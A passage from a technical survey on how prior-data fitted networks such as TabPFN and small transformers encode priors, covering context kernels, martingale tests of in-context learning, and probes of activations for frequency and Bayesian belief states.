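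Normalisation can also hide the prior over label scale. Suppose the software around a network shifts and rescales the context labels to mean 0 and variance 1, then reverses the change on the output. Multiplying every label by ten now multiplies every prediction by ten, whatever prior the network learned, so the predictions contain no information about the prior over label scale. Very small contexts lose even more information. Any two different labels become −1 and +1, so the network receives the same label values for 1 and 1.01 as for 1 and 11. This removes the evidence for the long lengthscale in the fair-coin example, which was the closeness of two neighbouring labels. With an empty context, there are no labels to normalise by, so the result depends on the programmer's default.

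### The context kernel

Another way to measure the prior is to change a context label slightly and see how far the prediction moves. *From Tables to Signals* (Zheng, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's context kernel as the derivative of its query predictions with respect to the context labels. This kernel is a matrix with a row for each query point and a column for each context example. Its entries are weights on the labels, not covariances as the word "kernel" might suggest.

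For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the mean prediction is the label vector y times a row of weights that depend only on the inputs and the prior. The derivative is therefore just those weights:

∂ŷ/∂y = k(x_q, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹

With one context example at x, the weight on its label is k(x_q, x)/(k(0) + σ²). For a squared exponential kernel with variance 1, noise variance 0.1, and a query at distance 1 from x, the weight is 0.607/1.1 = 0.55 if the lengthscale is 1 and 0.135/1.1 = 0.12 if it is 0.5. The two priors are therefore easy to tell apart, because raising the label by 1 raises the prediction by 0.55 under the first and 0.12 under the second.

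At distance zero the weight is 1/1.1 = 0.91 for both lengthscales. Dividing the weight of 0.55 by 0.91 gives 0.61, the value of the kernel. An experimenter can trace the shape of the kernel by moving the single example and recording the weight at each distance. A Fourier transform then gives the shape of the spectral density. The weights depend only on the ratio of the signal variance to the noise variance, so they can't determine either variance separately. The same ambiguity affected the trained weight γ in linear attention.

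### Nonlinearity as a test for a two-level prior

The Gaussian process formula is linear in the labels. A network that infers the lengthscale from the labels cannot be, because the labels then affect the prediction in two ways:

ŷ = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | y) (w_ℓ · y)

Here w_ℓ is the row of weights for lengthscale ℓ, and p(ℓ | y) is the posterior probability of that lengthscale. Changing a label changes both the number being weighted and the weights, because it changes how probable each lengthscale is. Priors of this kind are common in practice. For example, Müller and colleagues describe Gaussian process priors for PFNs that draw even the type of kernel at random.

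The fair-coin example shows how large the effect can be. The context inputs are 0 and 0.2, the query is at 0.4, and there is no noise.

| Labels at 0 and 0.2 | Exact prediction at 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 and −1 | −0.16 |
| 2 and 0 | −0.04 |

The labels in the last row are the sum of the labels in the first two, so a linear predictor would give 0.86 − 0.16 = 0.70 there. The exact answer is close to zero because a drop from 2 to 0 over so short a distance practically rules out the long lengthscale.

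The test needs at least two context examples, because a single label has the same distribution under either lengthscale and so leaves the odds unchanged. With equal odds on lengthscales 1 and 0.5, the one-example weight from the previous calculation would be 0.34, the average of 0.55 and 0.12, and the prediction would be linear in the label. An experimenter using only one-example contexts would recover the averaged kernel and miss the second level of the prior.

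Nonlinearity alone doesn't prove that a network infers a lengthscale, because unknown noise, a non-Gaussian prior or approximation error would also produce it. Stronger evidence would be predictions that match the exact values from the two-level model, or weights that fall off faster with distance when the labels vary quickly.

Zheng and colleagues motivate their definition with a single attention layer in which the queries and keys depend only on the inputs, and the values are the labels. The layer's output is linear in the labels, so it could not adapt a lengthscale to them. In a full PFN, attention weights in later layers can also depend on the labels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the context kernel is only a local linear description of such a network.

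### Frequency tests on TabPFN

Zheng and colleagues gave TabPFN version 2 samples from sine waves with frequencies between 0.5 and 20 cycles per unit of input. They recorded the spectral gain, meaning the amplitude of the predicted wave at the signal's frequency, where 1 is perfect reproduction. For comparison, they trained ordinary neural networks with one, three or five hidden layers from scratch on each signal. With 256 samples, TabPFN reproduced about as wide a range of frequencies as a well-trained deep network, and like the ordinary networks it favoured low frequencies.

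Zheng and colleagues then increased the context from 256 to 8,192 samples. TabPFN reproduced higher frequencies as the context grew, while the ordinary networks, trained for a fixed 1,000 epochs, hardly changed. Consistent with this, the eigenvalues of the context kernel, which show how strongly the network passes on different patterns in the labels, fell off more slowly as the context grew from 64 to 4,096 samples. They call this spectral adaptivity and conclude that the data in the context shape TabPFN's inductive bias.

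A prior that never changes would produce much the same result. For n equally spaced inputs on the unit interval, and ignoring the edges, a Gaussian process with spectral density S passes on a wave of frequency s with a gain of about

nS(s) / (nS(s) + σ²)

With lengthscale 0.1 and noise variance 0.1, the gain at 5 cycles per unit is 0.54 for 64 samples, 0.82 for 256 and 0.99 for 4,096. The gain rises because more data outweigh the prior's bias toward slowly varying functions, so a widening range of frequencies is not evidence that the network has inferred a new kernel. Zheng and colleagues also propose that the context kernel approaches the identity matrix as the context grows. But a network with exactly that kernel would copy the noise in every label, and their image experiments use TabPFN to remove noise.

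A single sine wave is also an awkward input for measuring a kernel. Under a two-level prior, a fast wave on its own is strong evidence for a short lengthscale, which raises the gain. If the same wave were added faintly to a slow trend, it might nearly disappear from the predictions. The gain measured on separate waves determines the response to their sum only if the predictor is linear.

The input encoding also had a large effect. Zheng and colleagues replaced the input with random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input at random frequencies. A larger scale means higher frequencies. A scale of 0.1 helped slightly, while scales of 0.3 and 1.0 let TabPFN recover much higher frequencies from the same number of samples. The highest frequency reached before the gain fell to 0.95 also differed between versions 2 and 2.5, though it rose with context size in both.

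An encoding can do this with the weights unchanged. For example, if the features are cos(4πx) and sin(4πx), inputs 0.5 apart become identical, so any smooth kernel on the features becomes a periodic kernel on x. A kernel measured from predictions therefore describes both the network and its preprocessing. McCarter, in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, found that the first TabPFN could neither fill gaps in periodic patterns nor continue them. The cause could be the training prior or, as with the original PFN's coin flips, the architecture. These tests also don't show whether TabPFN's activations contain the frequency of a context, a question researchers have investigated with probes.

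### Whether the predictions imply a single prior

All of these measurements assume that the network's predictions follow from one prior, which may not be true. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn an unknown distribution from a prior and then drawn each observation independently from that distribution. The network's predictions therefore follow from a prior over such distributions exactly when the sequences it generates by sampling its own predictions are exchangeable.

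PFNs without positional encodings ignore the order of context rows, but their predictions may still be inconsistent with any prior. Suppose a network predicts heads with probability 0.5 from an empty context, 0.7 after one head and 0.5 after one tail. Ignoring order doesn't constrain these predictions, because no context has more than one flip. The network generates a head followed by a tail with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and a tail followed by a head with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Any prior over the coin's bias would make these two probabilities equal.

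The same network also violates the martingale property, which is easier to test. Under this property, adding a label sampled from the network's own prediction leaves the next prediction unchanged on average. In the example, the average next prediction is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, up from 0.5, although the sampled flip contains no new information about the coin. Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, so a clear violation rules out a single exact prior. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a sequence can have the property without being exchangeable.

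Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran such tests on language models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. They gave each model 50 coin flips, sampled continuations, and compared early and late samples with those from an exact Bayesian model. Over 25 sampled flips, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models deviated more often. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated when the context was 100 draws from a normal distribution. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian. They mostly avoided long continuations because small errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one error.

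Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but ask how much the violations cost. They measure the cost with the same Kullback–Leibler term as in the PFN training loss, and split it into the loss that remains after averaging predictions over all orders of the examples, and a further loss from using just one order. For Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 256 coin flips in the context, the total was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction. (The scored predictions included a 1% share of the uniform distribution, to avoid probabilities near zero.)

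We can infer little about the prior from these small errors. After 77 heads in 256 flips, a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.3023, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, predicts 0.3016. These predictions diverge by about 0.000002 bits, thousands of times less than the error of either model. Priors matter mainly when the context is small, so a result from Chlon and colleagues is more relevant. They found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, by a margin that was largest for small contexts.

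### Martingale tests on prior-data fitted networks

Those language models weren't trained on datasets from a known prior, so their failures don't show whether PFNs fail too. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, tested TabPFN. They started with 25 numbers from a gamma distribution, then repeatedly sampled a label from TabPFN's prediction and added it to the context, for up to 1,000 steps. Under the martingale property, the average predictive distribution would have stayed the same, but it first became wider and later developed a long right tail.

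Nagler and Rügamer wanted to build martingale posteriors, a method from Fong and colleagues. It simulates the data not yet observed and computes the quantity of interest, such as a mean, from each completed dataset. The distribution of the results is the posterior. Because TabPFN failed the test, they used it only for the first prediction and then switched to an update rule that has the martingale property by construction. They point out that the implied prior then depends on both TabPFN and the update rule. Their posterior may be useful to a statistician, but it does not measure the prior TabPFN learned.

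Ng and colleagues kept TabPFN at every step and tested a weaker condition, which allows the average prediction to drift as long as the total drift over an infinite run is finite. Under this condition, the predictions settle down and sequences generated far into the run are almost exchangeable. In runs from 100 examples to 1,100, the total drift did not clearly level off, although any drift late in the runs was too small to distinguish from rounding error. The resulting intervals still contained the true value about as often as intended, but a method can achieve this without any prior behind it.

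The clearest positive result comes from a much simpler network, a small transformer trained on coin flips. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) weakens the condition further by letting upward and downward drifts cancel, and the transformer was consistent with this weaker version. The paper also estimates the transformer's posterior without sampling, from how much each real observation changed the prediction. After 200 flips, the estimate closely matched the exact posterior. For TabPFN, tests of these weaker conditions have been inconclusive because they require too much sampling.

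When Aswadi and colleagues gave the small regression network contexts generated from slopes that were not among its eight training vectors, the sampled slopes matched neither the posterior for the eight vectors nor the one for the normal distribution. The researchers could not tell whether the network has an unusual posterior on such contexts or whether its sampled sequences are too far from exchangeable for the slopes to represent a posterior at all. There is therefore no established posterior to compare with the results of probing the network's activations on those contexts.

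## Probing networks for the frequency content of their context

Researchers often study a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that takes the activations as input and predicts some property of the data. The network's weights stay frozen. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new contexts, the activations carry information about it. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for frequency in a PFN in *Amortized Spectral Kernel Discovery via Prior-Data Fitted Network*, which they later enlarged and retitled *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Frequency is a natural target because a network that adapts its predictions to the kernel behind a context has to pick up something about how fast the labels vary.

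### Keeping inputs and labels apart

The network in the first version used decoupled-value attention, a design from Sharma, Singh and Pareek (2025), in *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The original PFN adds the encoded input and the encoded label of each context example, so its queries, keys and values all depend on both. Decoupled-value attention computes them separately:

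Q = W_q φ(x),  K = W_k φ(x),  V = W_v ψ(y)

Here φ encodes inputs and ψ encodes labels. The inputs alone set the attention weights, and labels travel only in the values.

The design copies a feature of Gaussian processes, whose mean prediction is a sum of labels with weights that depend only on the inputs. The copy is imperfect because softmax weights are never negative. In the earlier context with examples at 0 and 0.2, a Gaussian process with lengthscale 1 predicts the label at 0.4 by giving the first label a weight of −0.96 and the second a weight of 1.92, which roughly extends the line through them. One attention layer cannot do this, so later layers have to compensate. Even so, the separation cut a transformer's mean squared error from 0.00024 to 0.00003 for five-dimensional inputs, though it made little difference for two-dimensional ones.

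One layer of this kind, like the single attention layer that Zheng and colleagues considered, is linear in the labels and could not infer a lengthscale. But in the six-layer network that Sharma and colleagues probed, labels can influence the attention weights from the second layer on, because the queries then come from the running latent.

The network's separate streams are useful for studying frequency. Every test signal uses the same grid of inputs, so the keys are always the same. The value at each position encodes a single label, and one label has no frequency. Averaging the values over positions reveals little about frequency, because shuffling the labels in time would leave the average unchanged. Only the latent, where attention combines labels according to their inputs, can hold much information about frequency.

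### One vector for each sinusoid

The later version compares this network with a PFN that uses the original attention and with TabPFN version 2.5. Sharma and colleagues trained the first two networks themselves on functions drawn from spectral-mixture priors. TabPFN was trained on data from structural causal models, with no explicit prior over frequencies.

The basic experiment uses 500 sinusoids, sin(2πft + φ), with frequencies drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 5 Hz and random phases. Each has 200 points between t = −1 and t = 1 and completes between one and ten cycles. For each sinusoid, the researchers averaged the final layer's latent vectors over positions. This pooled latent has 128 coordinates in the decoupled network and 192 in TabPFN.

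The average of the sinusoid itself over this interval is sin(φ)·sin(2πf)/(2πf). This is a poor guide to the frequency, because it is zero for any whole number of cycles and otherwise its sign depends on the random phase. If the latent were a linear function of the labels, its average would be just as uninformative, so some nonlinear step must come before the averaging. Sharma and colleagues have not traced the computation, but they suggest that the feed-forward layers do something like a periodogram. This classical estimate of a spectrum squares a signal's response at each frequency, so that positive and negative parts no longer cancel.

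The first two measurements need no trained probe. The first correlates the difference in frequency between two sinusoids with the distance between their pooled latents, across all pairs of sinusoids (about 125,000). A correlation of 1 would mean that the latents lie on a straight line, spaced in proportion to frequency. The second uses the first principal component of the pooled latents, the direction in which they vary most, which is computed without using frequency. It correlates each sinusoid's position along that direction with its frequency.

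The probes come next. The linear probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The nonlinear probe is a feed-forward network with three hidden layers. The researchers trained them on 65% of a new set of signals (2,000 in total, or 1,000 for the PFN with original attention) and tested them on 20%. The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. A second target was the mixing weight a in signals of the form

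a·sin(2πf₁t + φ₁) + (1 − a)·sin(2πf₂t + φ₂)

| Measurement on the pooled latent | PFN, original attention | TabPFN 2.5 | PFN, decoupled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency differences and latent distances | 0.615 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| Correlation between frequency and first principal component | 0.812 | 0.882 | 0.981 |
| Frequency, linear probe (R²) | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Frequency, nonlinear probe (R²) | 0.946 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
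| Mixing weight, linear probe (R²) | 0.934 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| Mixing weight, nonlinear probe (R²) | 0.913 | 0.976 | 0.999 |

The correlations in the first row can be high even when much of a latent's variation is unrelated to frequency. If a latent had only two coordinates, one proportional to frequency and the other unrelated to it, both uniformly distributed over ranges of equal width, the correlation between distances would still be 0.69. The PFN with original attention falls below that value and TabPFN is a little above it, so their latents must vary with something besides frequency or follow a curved path as frequency changes.

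The second row is stronger evidence for the decoupled network than for TabPFN. Over this range, a direction that tracked the logarithm of frequency would have a correlation of 0.96 with frequency itself, so TabPFN's 0.882 does not show whether the direction tracks frequency or its logarithm. The linear probe is fitted to find the best direction, and its R² of 0.993 in TabPFN shows that some direction follows frequency almost exactly.

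Sharma and colleagues relate the ranking of the three networks to how well their attention separates inputs from labels. The comparison between the two PFNs they trained supports this, since both learned from spectral-mixture priors. TabPFN differs from those two in training data, depth and architecture, so its middle ranking could have several causes.

### What an untrained network already contains

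The nonlinear probe is not meaningfully better than the linear one. The differences in R² are all about 0.02 or less, and the nonlinear probe does slightly worse on two of the networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that training has put frequency into a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum. To check that training was responsible, they repeated the probing on a network with random weights.

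| Probe on the random network | Frequency (R²) | Mixing weight (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Nonlinear | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |

A random network scrambles its input but may preserve the information in it, so the nonlinear probe can learn to compute the frequency from the scrambled version. For a latent with 128 coordinates, that probe has about 74,000 weights and the linear probe has 128. A score of 0.99 on a random network doesn't show that the network represents frequency in any interesting sense, so the same score on a trained network is no evidence that it does. The linear probe is more informative here because its score depends heavily on the network's training.

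Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, used linear probes to measure how easily classes could be separated at successive layers of a network. A more flexible probe, however, may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for language models with a control task, which keeps the network's activations but replaces the real targets with a random one for each type of word. The network cannot have learned these random targets, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A good probe therefore does well on the real task and badly on the control.

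The random-weight experiment keeps the targets and randomises the network, so it measures how much training adds. A control task instead measures how much the probe can memorise. For sinusoids, a control task could divide the frequency range into narrow bands, assign each band a random number, and test whether the probe can predict that number for new signals from the same bands. A linear probe would fail if the latent moved along a straight line, though a nonlinear probe might succeed. If the latent instead followed a path that bends through many dimensions, even a linear probe could fit arbitrary targets, and the two controls could lead to different conclusions.

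The random network also provides a baseline for the scores. A linear probe on this untrained network reaches an R² of 0.64 for the mixing weight, so the trained network's 0.934 for the mixing weight can't be compared directly with its 0.967 for frequency. Each architecture needs its own baseline, but Sharma and colleagues report only one random network. They identify it as the PFN with original attention, although the scores of at least 0.99 that they give for its trained counterpart fit the decoupled network better. A random TabPFN, with 24 blocks and a different layout, could score higher or lower, so it is unclear how much of TabPFN's 0.993 comes from training.

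### Two frequencies and their amplitudes

A single sinusoid is also a weak test signal because its frequency is proportional to how fast its labels change, which a network could track without representing a spectrum. With 200 points over two units of time, the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring labels is about 0.022 at 0.5 Hz and 0.22 at 5 Hz, whatever the phase. A latent that encoded only this roughness would pass all the tests so far. Roughness is useful for prediction, but a spectral density contains much more information, such as where its peaks are.

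Signals with two frequencies can show whether the latent encodes spectral structure or only roughness, because a single roughness value cannot determine both frequencies. If the researchers drew both from the same uniform range and labelled the lower one f₁, the two would be correlated, but a linear readout of a single number could still explain at most 75% of their variance. The linear probe on the decoupled network scored 0.96 for the two frequencies, so the latent seems to contain more than roughness. This score is better evidence for spectral structure than the near-perfect scores on single sinusoids.

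The same kind of probe scored only 0.50 when it had to predict both frequencies and both amplitudes. If this score is a plain average over the four targets, a probe that recovered the frequencies (0.96 each) but learned nothing about the amplitudes (0 each) would score about the same, 0.48. The results for TabPFN fit this pattern, since the probe on TabPFN recovered the two frequencies but predicted the relative amplitudes poorly.

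Part of this failure comes from normalising the labels, which removes their overall scale, rather than from the network. Sharma and colleagues prove that one normalised function determines the weights of the peaks in a spectral mixture only up to a common factor. But rescaling preserves the ratio of the two amplitudes, so a network that represented the whole spectrum should also represent that ratio. The success with the mixing weight, which is also a relative amplitude, does not show that the network represents the whole spectrum. If the two frequencies were fixed in that task, only the mixing weight and the phases varied between signals, and a probe could have recovered the weight from roughness alone.

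Sharma and colleagues blame average pooling, which weights every position equally. They replaced it with attention pooling, in which the probe learns several weightings of the positions. The next table gives the results for nonlinear probes on the decoupled network.

| Number of spectral parameters to recover | Average over positions (R²) | Attention pooling (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
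| 2 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.610 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.404 |

Attention pooling recovers about 11% of the missing variance for both four and six parameters, so uniform averaging accounts for at most a small part of it. These probes are already nonlinear, so the main problem is not that the information is in a nonlinear form either.

The network could be using the amplitudes even if a probe fails to find them. Each attention layer of the decoupled network can read the labels again through the values. The network could therefore build a prediction at one position from nearby labels, which already reflect the amplitudes, without storing a summary of the amplitudes themselves. That would be a reasonable way to predict, but it would leave no complete spectral density for a probe to find.

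### Random functions instead of sinusoids

Priors used in practice generate irregular functions more often than pure sinusoids, so Sharma and colleagues drew 500 functions of five inputs from Gaussian processes and passed them through TabPFN. The lengthscales ranged from 0.05 to 10, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. For the squared exponential kernel, they took the frequency to be 1/(2πℓ), the width of the kernel's spectral density. Distances between latents correlated with distances between frequencies at 0.815, and the first principal component correlated with frequency at 0.900. For the rougher Matérn-3/2 kernel, the correlations were 0.861 and 0.928. All four are higher than TabPFN's correlations on sinusoids.

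These results extend the finding beyond signals with a single frequency, but the shortest lengthscales are a problem in five dimensions, where random points are usually far apart. If 200 random points filled a unit cube, a typical point would be about 0.25 from its nearest neighbour. The correlation between two labels at that distance is 0.04 with a lengthscale of 0.1 and practically zero with a lengthscale of 0.05, so the context looks like noise. Lengthscales between 0.05 and 0.1 make up the upper half of the frequency range, so in such a cube part of the correlation with frequency could come from a latent that separates predictable contexts from unpredictable ones.

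One-dimensional functions avoid this difficulty, and the decoupled network did much worse on them than on sinusoids. For functions with a squared exponential kernel and lengthscales from 0.05 to 2, the five highest correlations between a principal component and the lengthscale were 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.18. Because principal components are uncorrelated with one another, their squared correlations with the lengthscale can be added, and together these five components explain about 30% of its variance.

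Some of the drop comes from using lengthscale as the target. Because the relation is curved, a component exactly proportional to 1/ℓ would have a correlation of only 0.68 with ℓ over this range, but that is still far above 0.30. Sharma and colleagues attribute the spread over many components to the network's narrow training distribution of spectral mixtures. If they are right, the single clean axis for sinusoids depends on how closely the test signals resemble the training data. A linear probe might still find the lengthscale by combining many components, but no single component dominates as one does for sinusoids.

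### Which part of the network holds the frequency

Sharma and colleagues also applied the distance measurement to the pooled values and found correlations of 0.19 in the decoupled network, 0.53 in the PFN with original attention, and 0.79 in TabPFN. Linear probes on the decoupled network recovered frequency much better from the latent than from the values, with an R² of 0.98 versus 0.21 for a single frequency and 0.96 versus 0.00 for two. The researchers conclude that the attention design determines where frequency information is located, but not whether the network has it.

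The low figure for the decoupled network follows almost directly from its construction. Its pooled values depend only on which labels occur and how often, and over whole cycles a sinusoid has the same distribution of values at every frequency. The remaining 0.19 probably comes from signals that stop partway through a cycle. In the other two networks, the values are linear functions of the residual stream, so anything a linear probe can read from the residual stream can probably be read from the values too. TabPFN's 0.79 for values and 0.765 for the latent are therefore best understood as measurements of the same activity, not of separate stores of information.

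The name for the probed location changed between versions of the study. The January version, which covered only the decoupled architecture, attributed the frequency information to the output of attention. The version with three networks refers to a "latent attention score" and defines it as QKᵀ/√d. The probes can't have read that, because QKᵀ has one number for each pair of positions, whereas the pooled latent has one for each of the network's 128 or 192 coordinates. The attention scores in the first layer of the decoupled network also couldn't contain the frequency, because they depend only on the inputs, which are the same for all the sinusoids. The latest revision, which adds more networks, measures the residual stream.

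Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so finding frequency there at the final layer doesn't show which layer added it, or whether it was an attention layer or a feed-forward layer. The evidence supports only the broader claim that each network's residual stream comes to contain the frequency of its context.

In the decoupled network, the correlation between frequency differences and latent distances peaked at 0.95 in the second of six layers, then declined to 0.852 in the final layer. In TabPFN, it levelled off near 0.93 by the twelfth of 24 blocks, then declined to 0.765. Probing only the final layer therefore understates how closely the latents follow frequency in the middle of the network. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the last layers reorganise the latent to produce the predictive distribution. This is plausible because the network has to output label probabilities,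 not a frequency, but the correlations alone don't show it.

### Frequency, prediction and the prior

The experimenters chose to probe for frequency, but a successful probe shows only that the latent contains something from which one can calculate frequency. For single sinusoids, that could be roughness or the number of times the signal crosses zero. To show that a network is organised around frequency in particular, an experimenter would have to vary these quantities separately and compare probes for each. The two-frequency signals are a first step towards separating them.

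A network may also contain information that it never uses. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that probing finds correlations and leaves open whether the network relies on what the probe has found. For example, a linear probe can explain 64% of the variance in the mixing weight from the activations of the random network, even though that network was never trained to predict anything. Sharma and colleagues tested separately whether information is used, by replacing latents during a prediction.

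Even when the network uses a frequency, that frequency is a property of the context, not part of the prior. Sharma and colleagues argue that because TabPFN shows the same organisation as networks trained on spectral mixtures, the organisation is a general property of PFNs on continuous data and not a product of the training prior. They later trained small networks on decision trees to test this further. The more widely the organisation appears across networks with different priors, the less we can learn from it about any one network's prior.

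The test signals make the prior even harder to detect, because 200 evenly spaced points over two units of time determine the frequency almost completely. Even if the labels had noise with a variance of 0.1, the standard error of the best frequency estimate would be about 0.009 Hz. A prior that strongly favours low frequencies, with a density that falls by a factor of 2.7 for every additional hertz, would then lower the estimate by less than 0.0001 Hz compared with a flat prior, far too little for any of these probes to detect. With eight points spread over half a unit of time and a noise variance of 0.5, the same approximation gives a shift of about 0.15 Hz. On short, noisy contexts like these, the frequency estimates of two networks with different priors should differ measurably for the same signal.

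## Probing sequence models for posterior beliefs

The frequency probes compared activations with the true frequency of a signal. Several groups have instead compared activations with what a Bayesian would infer, using tasks simple enough that the posterior can be computed exactly. Most of their networks are sequence models, transformers that read one symbol or number at a time and predict the next. Each position in a sequence then provides a context of a different length, which helps because a prior matters more when the context is short.

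### How a probe can miss the prior

Suppose a program draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws n observations around μ with noise variance 1. If x̄ is the average of the observations, the posterior mean of μ is

n/(n + 1) · x̄

The prior contributes the factor n/(n + 1), which pulls the estimate from the data average towards zero. If the prior variance is 0.1 instead, the factor is n/(n + 10).

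| Observations n | Factor, prior variance 1 | Factor, prior variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

For any fixed n, the factor is constant, and a linear probe can fit any scale. On contexts of ten observations, a probe for the posterior mean therefore gets exactly the same R² as a probe for the sample mean, so its success doesn't show whether the network applies a prior.

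Testing one probe at several context lengths distinguishes activations that contain the posterior mean from those that contain only the sample mean, x̄. If the activations contain only x̄, a probe fitted to the posterior mean on contexts of one observation multiplies x̄ by 0.50, so its readings on contexts of 100 observations are about half the correct size. If the activations contain the posterior mean itself, the same probe works at both lengths.

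R² is a poor way to detect this. The wrongly scaled probe would still score 0.75 on the longer contexts, and a probe fitted to equal numbers of contexts with 1, 10 and 100 observations would score 0.91 even if only the sample mean were available to it. Measuring the factor at each length and comparing it with the table is a better test, and would also show which prior the network had learned. Even this test can miss a prior if the network keeps x̄ and n separate and combines them only at the output.

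### Sufficient statistics

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) ran an experiment close to this example in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* They began with what a network has to retain from the context to predict the next observation. A statistic is sufficient for prediction if the next observation depends on the context only through that statistic. For draws from a normal distribution, the count, mean and variance of the sample are enough. A network that predicts perfectly from one activation vector must therefore encode a sufficient statistic in that vector, though not necessarily in linear form.

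In one study, researchers trained three-layer transformers on 10,000 sequences of 500 numbers, with a different mean and variance for each sequence. Linear probes at the last position recovered the sample statistics, even when the test sequences came from a prior centred on 5 instead of 1, as in training. Probes also recovered the moments of the posterior, although the higher moments needed a probe with a hidden layer.

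These posterior probes all used the full 500 numbers. Under the training prior, the posterior mean at that length is (1 + 500x̄)/501, so the data have a weight of 0.998. For a sequence that averages 5, the posterior mean is 4.99, which is too close to 5 for the probes to distinguish a network that applied the prior from one that ignored it. After ten numbers with the same average, the posterior mean would have been 4.64. Zhang and colleagues probed at the tenth position, but only for the sample statistics and the individual numbers. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly and the other nine only roughly, which suggests the network keeps a summary rather than a list.

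In another task, the data were random points inside a hidden rectangle, one of 784 on a grid. A linear probe with a softmax identified the rectangle with 87.3% accuracy from 20 points and 99.5% from 50, using a separate dataset for each length. The prior was uniform, so its probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule and it affects the posterior only through the list of allowed rectangles. The experimenters built that list into the probe by giving it one output for each rectangle.

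### Belief states as points in a triangle

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. State S₀ always emits 0, S₁ always emits 1, and S_R emits either with equal probability. An observer who does not know where in the pattern the sequence began starts by giving the three states equal probability, then updates these probabilities after each symbol.

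| Symbols seen | P(S₀) | P(S₁) | P(S_R) | P(next symbol is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three state probabilities sum to one, so each row is a point in a triangle (a simplex) where each corner represents certainty about one state. The first row is the centre, and the third is the midpoint of an edge. These two beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for later ones. If the next symbol is 0, the probability that the symbol after it is 1 is 1 for the third row and 2/3 for the first.

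The same hidden Markov model generates every training sequence, so its transition probabilities and starting distribution are part of the prior. The observer's current belief depends on the context.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on ten-symbol sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The exact beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal in the triangle of possible probabilities. A single linear map plus a constant, fitted from the final residual stream to these beliefs, reproduced the fractal, including for sequences left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

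Because one map covers all ten positions, this experiment does compare context lengths. In Mess3, each state has a 90% chance of persisting and a symbol that it favours. After one A, the state that favours A has a probability of 0.85, and after two it has a probability of 0.975. If the state changed completely at random at every step, a second A would leave the probability at 0.85. The same map can give the right answer for both contexts only if the activations reflect how persistent the states are, which the network could only have learned in training. The controls did not test how well the same activations would fit beliefs calculated with the wrong persistence, so it is unclear how precise this evidence is.

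Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its beliefs are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so the map may only be recovering the network's output in another form. The researchers therefore trained a second network on two random bits followed by a third that shows whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol predictions. Distances between the beliefs read from the activations matched distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The map worked only when it used the activations of all layers together. A transformer built by hand solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear representation is not inevitable.

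Zhang and colleagues obtained a compatible result with four hidden states and 64 symbols. Their probe recovered the posterior over the next state with 90.8% accuracy. Probing the same activations for the next state on the single most likely path, which prediction does not require, gave 59.8% accuracy. This rose to 80.8% once the network had seen the next symbol.

### A training constant in the attention pattern

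In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 update their beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not tested. Exact updating goes through the sequence one symbol at a time, but an attention layer handles all earlier symbols at once. In their theory, the layer starts from the prior belief and adds a separate correction for each symbol. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, each step back in the sequence shrinks the correction to 1 − 3x times its size.

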